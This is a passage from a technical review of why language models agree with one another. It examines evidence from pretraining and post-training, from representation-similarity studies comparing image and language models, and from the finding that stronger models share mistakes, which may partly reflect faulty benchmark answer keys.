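Some developers release the base model and a copy from each later stage of training. If agreement appeared only after post-training, pretraining text alone couldn't explain it. Parikh ran the 96 prompts on three such series and checked how often each version gave the most common answer among the 105 models.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
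|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Part of the large rise after supervised fine-tuning comes from learning to answer questions at all. Parikh therefore looked at the probabilities the base models gave to about six of the most popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and fine-tuning didn't raise that share. So the preference for popular answers like "oak" mostly comes from pretraining, and post-training makes models give those answers more consistently.

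"Serendipity" is an exception. The larger OLMo base model never picked it in 199 answers. After supervised fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14%, although later stages reduced this to 2%. The fine-tuning data included a simulated tool for choosing random words, and "serendipity" was the word the tool returned most often. The model may have learned to pick the word from those examples, but Parikh didn't retrain it without them.

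In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) found a similar case in fiction. They collected 20,000 stories from four models by different organisations, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "clockmaker" and the name "Elias". "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in recent English novels. All 11 words were far rarer in Olmo 3's pretraining text than in the models' stories. In its post-training data, 3,053 of 78,958 stories used at least one of them, and the share was higher in the later stages. This suggests that the pattern comes from post-training, but it doesn't explain why such a small share of stories would have so much influence.

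Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested what fine-tuning can introduce. They trained a Llama base model on about 1,000 example replies, adding one metaphor for each of five topics. When the metaphor was already the model's favourite for its topic, it made up 48% to 92% of later answers. The model didn't learn implausible metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, from a single example. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning amplifies shared favourites but doesn't introduce them. However, five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to teach it, which limits that claim.

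The researchers also found that base models agreed on some metaphors. When the prompt began like a helpful assistant's reply, base models from three developers most often described doubt as a shadow and language as a bridge. They differed on time, which Llama most often described as a river, and OLMo and Qwen as a thief. These models had no post-training, so the matches probably come from pretraining text. However, that text may include chatbot conversations, which could introduce metaphors that other companies' models picked up in post-training.

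*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) found that when base models picked random numbers, their choices depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. After supervised fine-tuning, the choices hardly varied with wording and resembled one of the patterns the base model had shown. A pattern from OLMo 2's base model also predicted the choices of Tülu 3, which has a different base model. This is weaker evidence for a common origin in pretraining text than it appears, because the pattern was chosen as the closest match out of 100, and the same institute post-trained both models with closely related methods.

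Post-training can also make one model's answers less varied without making it agree with others, because two models that each settle on one answer may settle on different ones. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3 built from the same base model. Two versions that went through all the usual post-training stages kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety in meaning, while versions trained only by reinforcement learning kept 93% on average.

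Models can differ even when their post-training data are the same. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score replies during post-training to represent people's preferences. One developer had trained two of them on identical preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version scored forms of "Love" highest, and the Llama version scored forms of "Freedom" highest. The researchers traced the difference to the base models and found it again when they trained their own reward models on matched data.

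Comparing base models with post-trained ones can't separate the effect of pretraining text from the effect of human preferences, because the text already reflects those preferences. Post-training may then reinforce them. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people who rate replies favour those a base model was already likely to produce, even when choosing among equally correct replies.

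To separate the effects of pretraining text and post-training, researchers would need base models trained on text that doesn't overlap. They would post-train one version of each model on a shared set of examples and another on a set unique to that model. A simpler first step would be to have the base version of Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, complete a sentence that calls for the name of a tree. If it also favoured "oak", neither chatbot output nor modern post-training could explain its preference.

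## Does growing agreement among stronger models show convergence on reality?

Stronger models agree more than weaker ones in several ways, either because they capture more about the same world or because they have learned more of the same text. Language models and image models seemed to grow more alike as they improved, which looks like evidence for the first explanation. But stronger language models also make more similar mistakes, which that explanation doesn't obviously account for.

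### Pictures and captions

In 2024, Huh and colleagues measured how similarly 78 image models represented photographs of places. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had representations more like one another's than models that did badly.

They then took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to image models and the captions to language models, and checked whether both kinds of model placed the same items close together. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher neighbour overlap with the image models. Most of the image models had learned from pictures without captions, so the trend suggested that both kinds of model were learning about the things in the pictures.

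The overlap reached only 0.16, on a scale where identical neighbourhoods would score 1 and chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the overlap, so some of the gap probably came from information missing from short captions.

### The trend after correcting for chance

Larger models tend to get higher similarity scores by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison and corrected each score with shuffled pairings. They used the same number of Wikipedia pairs and tested 204 combinations of an image model and a language model. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

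| Score | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (the mismatch left after rotating one model's representations to fit the other's) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together but not on the overall geometry. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no match after correction, so the models didn't agree on how far apart neighbours are either. Similarly, video models' neighbour overlap with language models rose with capability if the video model was large enough, while corrected CKA showed no trend.

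### Ten neighbours among millions of pictures

An item's nearest neighbour in a small collection may not be very similar to it. If a collection contains only a few vehicles, almost any sensible model will place them nearest to a photograph of a car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for neighbours in much larger collections. For the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million.

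Chance overlap in the largest collection is below one in a million, so even an overlap of 0.008 reflects something the models share. But pairs of the same kind, such as two language models, had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Given a picture of a car, an image model might reasonably find cars in the same pose, while a language model might reasonably find captions about the same make of car, and these choices wouldn't match.

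When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. The models evidently agree on broad categories, which Koepke and colleagues find unsurprising because the models' training data come from the same internet. Among a million pictures, stronger models agreed more when the researchers counted the nearest 1%, but not when they counted the nearest ten.

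Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the 2024 trend continued in newer models, using 55 language models in total. They fitted a line to the older models and used it to predict the newer models' overlap with DINOv2. When they measured capability with four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line's predictions were worse than using the newer models' average overlap for every model. The predictions were somewhat better when they measured capability by text prediction or everyday common sense. Overlap may therefore depend more on how well a model predicts ordinary text than on how well it reasons. The image model's limits could also have held overlap down, although overlap levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2.

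### How much depends on the measure

*From Plato to Aristotle* argues that both the loss of the CKA trend and the collapse of neighbour overlap depend partly on how researchers measure similarity. Comparing a fixed number of neighbours in a growing collection tests ever finer distinctions, so overlap should fall somewhat. But each doubling of the collection reduced overlap by about a third between an image model and a language model, about 14% between two image models, and less than 1% between two language models that differed only in seed. Image and language models therefore do seem to differ in fine detail.

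The paper also argues against correcting CKA for chance after searching for the best-matching layers, because the chance level that sets the threshold can rise faster with model size than the score does. The table shows the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size in four families. A correlation of 1 means CKA always rises with size, and -1 means it always falls.

| Language models | Parameters | Before correction | After correction |
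|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | -0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | -0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the researchers compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families, so the method may have removed a real trend. The evidence for a real trend is not strong, though, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three model sizes each, too few for a statistically significant result.

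Limiting extreme values before comparing representations mattered even more. With this step, which is part of the original 2024 procedure, both CKA and neighbour overlap at a fixed middle layer rose with the size of the BLOOMZ models, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.84. Without it, the correlations were -1.00 and -0.92, so even the neighbour trend, which had survived the correction for chance, reversed.

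*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates agreement about relations between inputs from agreement about distances, and reports that the relations converge globally as well as locally. Its global evidence comes from spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that join all the inputs. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* found that about 88% of the links two models shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local result.

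It therefore remains unclear whether image and language models are converging on a common geometry. The evidence that they share broad categories is stronger, but people use those same categories when choosing what to photograph and how to describe it. Usama and Chang also found that language models' representations were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Examining models' mistakes is a more direct way to test whether they are converging on the truth.

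### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues analysed 130 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with up to ten options per question, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA, which measures agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce, rose with accuracy on both tests.

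Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate how accuracy, a shared developer and other features relate to shared errors. Their data came from two leaderboards and an experiment in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The table gives their estimates. The baseline is a pair of models of average accuracy from different companies and, on the larger leaderboard, with different architectures. The accuracy row is the sum of three coefficients and shows the effect of making both models one standard deviation more accurate.

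| | Smaller leaderboard (71 models) | Larger leaderboard (349 models) | Résumés (20 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Same wrong option when both are wrong | Same wrong option when both are wrong | Correlation of errors |
| Baseline | 60.2% | 39.8% | 0.65 |
| Same company | +2.2 points | +6.6 points | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Same base architecture | Not included | +7.6 points | Not included |
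| Both models more accurate | +13.6 points | +5.0 points | +0.09 |
| Variation explained | 61% | 34% | 42% |

Accuracy matters far more than a shared company on the smaller leaderboard, but on the larger one a shared company or architecture matters more than one standard deviation of accuracy. This may be partly because the regression for the smaller leaderboard leaves out architecture and size, which were not consistently available. If strong models there have similar designs, the regression would attribute some of the effect of design to accuracy.

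The résumé result is weaker evidence of shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues defined a model's error as its rating minus a human rating, and they acknowledge that such ratings are subjective. Any quirk in the human rating enters both models' errors. As with luck in forecasting, this would make the errors of more accurate models correlate more even if the models shared no mistakes.

Post-training seems to contribute to the trend Goel and colleagues found, since it was steeper among models trained to follow instructions than among base models. They also compared a Falcon transformer with Llama and Mistral transformers of similar accuracy. CAPA was 0.02 to 0.04 between the base versions and 0.16 to 0.17 between the instruction-tuned ones. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers use similar instruction data.

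Architecture had a smaller effect in the same comparison. A Falcon model built on Mamba, a non-transformer architecture, had a CAPA of 0.06 with the Falcon transformer but only 0.01 to 0.02 with the Llama and Mistral base models. The two Falcon models come from the same developer and may have agreed more because they had more training data in common. This evidence is only suggestive because the comparison includes so few models.

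### Why a common truth doesn't predict common mistakes

As two models learn more facts, they agree more often overall, but their remaining mistakes need not become more alike. If their errors are independent and spread evenly across the three wrong options of a four-option question, two models that both answer wrongly will choose the same option a third of the time, whatever their accuracy. Convergence on the truth therefore doesn't explain why models increasingly make the same mistakes.

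The world can still contribute to shared mistakes indirectly. In the car-wash question, models applied a sound rule about short distances to a case where it didn't work. Stronger models may learn more such rules and misapply them in the same way, in which case their agreement wouldn't show that they had found the truth.

The trend also doesn't prove that stronger models share more false beliefs. Two other causes could produce it even if the only change in the models were greater accuracy.

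### Questions with one tempting wrong answer

As models improve, they stop making easy mistakes, and the questions they still get wrong may be those with one especially tempting wrong option. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10% of questions have such an option, and every model has a 50% chance of choosing it. On all other questions, errors are independent and spread evenly over three wrong options.

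If models get 40% of ordinary questions wrong, two models that are both wrong will agree 43% of the time. If they get only 5% of ordinary questions wrong, they will agree 94% of the time. The models are no more likely to fall for a trap than before, but traps now make up most of the questions they both get wrong.

Goel and colleagues found that CAPA was similar for easy and hard questions, with only a slight increase for the hardest. They take this as evidence that difficulty doesn't explain the trend. However, they counted a question as hard if few models answered it correctly, and such a question need not have a single tempting wrong option. A better check would compare models with a baseline for each question, such as the one Tieman and Markou built from other models' wrong answers. Weak and strong models would need the same baseline, since one built only from strong models could remove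 the trend under study.

### What a few wrong answer keys can do

Alternatively, the models may be right and the answer key wrong. Suppose the key is wrong for a share $m$ of four-option questions, and each model independently finds the true answer with probability $a$. On a question with a correct key, both models are wrong with probability $(1-a)^2$ and give the same wrong answer in a third of those cases.

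On a question with a wrong key, a model counts as right only if it happens to pick the option in the key, which has a probability of $(1-a)/3$. It therefore counts as wrong with probability $(2+a)/3$. Two models that both count as wrong agree if both give the true answer or both pick the same one of the two remaining options. The rate of agreement when both count as wrong is therefore

$$\frac{(1-m)\dfrac{(1-a)^2}{3}+m\left[a^2+2\left(\dfrac{1-a}{3}\right)^2\right]}{(1-m)(1-a)^2+m\left(\dfrac{2+a}{3}\right)^2}.$$

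The table uses $m=5\%$. CAPA assumes that each model puts all its probability on one option.

| True accuracy | Accuracy according to the key | Joint failures that come from a wrong key | Agreement when both count as wrong | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 20% | 37% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 67% | 32% | 43% | 0.07 |
| 80% | 76% | 53% | 55% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 86% | 83% | 78% | 0.28 |
| 95% | 90% | 95% | 91% | 0.47 |

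At 60% accuracy, the models make so many ordinary mistakes that a few errors in the answer key hardly matter. At 95%, nearly all their joint failures are questions where the key is wrong and both models give the correct answer. In this example, the apparent growing tendency to share mistakes is entirely convergence on the truth.

Wrong keys can't explain most of the agreement on the larger leaderboard. Most of its questions have ten options, and its models often answered many of them incorrectly. In Goel and colleagues' data, for example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered 51% of a selection of MMLU-Pro questions correctly. If 5% of the keys were wrong and errors were otherwise independent, two models with a true accuracy of 50% would agree on only 14% of their joint failures on ten-option questions, compared with the leaderboard average of 42%. Wrong keys could matter much more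 on the smaller leaderboard, where questions have four options, and for today's stronger models.

### How common are wrong keys?

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined 103 image classifiers on a benchmark of 10,980 images. The five most accurate models each made 42% to 48% of their errors on images that were mislabelled, according to corrected labels or two judges. The benchmark was screened for images that models fail on, which concentrates bad labels, so the share is presumably lower in ordinary tests.

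Agreement among models can point to possible errors in a benchmark's answer key. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) studied three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about pictures. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after shuffling the questions. On 134 questions, or 8.9%, all usable answers agreed with one another and contradicted the key. The study treats these questions only as candidates for correction, because models can also share a mistake.

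In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), all seven runs agreed on an answer that differed from the answer key on two questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers checked three questions by hand, including one of these two. They found independent support for the key being wrong only on the question where all the runs had agreed. Of the other two, one was ambiguous and one listed the same wrong option twice.

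Testing models on a second benchmark may not avoid the problem. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in older tests, including MMLU-Pro, reappear in newer ones that reuse their questions. If both tests contain the same faulty questions, the second result doesn't independently confirm the first.

### Evidence from 2026 models

Recent models still get some of the same questions wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models from 21 families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a smaller group of 15 leading models, all were wrong on 16 of 480 questions (3.3%) from a mix of easier tests and on 6 of 200 (3.0%) from MMLU-Pro. These rates were far higher than expected from the correlations between pairs of models, even when the researchers kept only one model per company.

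A faulty answer key alone could produce such a result. If 5% of the key's answers were wrong and each model's true accuracy were 95%, 15 otherwise independent models would all be marked wrong on about 3.9% of four-option questions. With a perfect key, this would almost never happen. The observed rates could therefore reflect real blind spots or errors in the key, and someone would have to check those 22 questions to find out. The study also counts joint failures whether or not the models gave the same answer, so it doesn't directly test the trend that Kim and colleagues reported.

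*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some wrong answers, which they gave consistently when asked the same question repeatedly. On one question, all four models tested gave the same answer, which differed from the answer key. The study lists shared training data, shared misconceptions and faulty questions as possible causes. The sample is too small to show which of these explains the agreement, and one comparison uses only 12 questions that both models missed.

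The format of a test can also lead models to make similar errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern in 24 models' errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. That pattern depended mainly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Letter preferences matter most when a model is guessing, so they would tend to make weak models agree and probably don't explain greater agreement among strong ones.

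No published study appears to have repeated Kim and colleagues' regression on the leading models of 2026 with a corrected answer key. Doing so would take fairly few resources and would show how much of the trend, if any, is due to shared mistakes.

### Varying capability and corpora separately

Even with a perfect answer key, comparing released models couldn't show why shared mistakes increase, because capability and shared text tend to grow together. Suppose two companies each collect a random 10% of the available web. On average, 10% of each company's documents will also be in the other's corpus. If each collects 80%, the overlap rises to 80%. Developers of stronger models have generally used more text, so their corpora may overlap more even if each company collects its text independently.

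To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could train models of several sizes on one corpus and models of the same sizes on a disjoint corpus, with several seeds for each. Experts would check the answer key first. The table shows whether agreement on wrong answers should rise with capability under each explanation.

| Cause of the trend | Same corpus, correct key | Disjoint corpora, correct key | Further test |
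|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys | No rise | No rise | Restoring the original key should bring the trend back |
| Tempting wrong options | Rise | Rise | Removing questions on which students favour one wrong option should weaken it |
| Shared documents | Rise | Little or no rise | Adding the same documents to both corpora should bring it back |
| Similar model-building | Rise | Rise | Using different designs and training methods should weaken it |

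Stronger models may agree more often on wrong answers because some wrong options are tempting or because both training corpora repeat the same misconceptions. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could plant false claims about invented subjects, either the same claims in both corpora or different claims in each. If shared claims cause the trend, agreement on wrong answers should rise with capability only when the planted claims are the same.

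The same experiment could test convergence on the truth directly if each corpus also included enough evidence for a capable model to work out the right answer. If models converge on the truth as they get stronger, the stronger ones should abandon the planted falsehoods and agree on the right answer, even when their corpora don't overlap. Krestnikov's experiments give some reason to doubt that size alone is enough to produce this result, but those corpora contained little evidence against the false rules.
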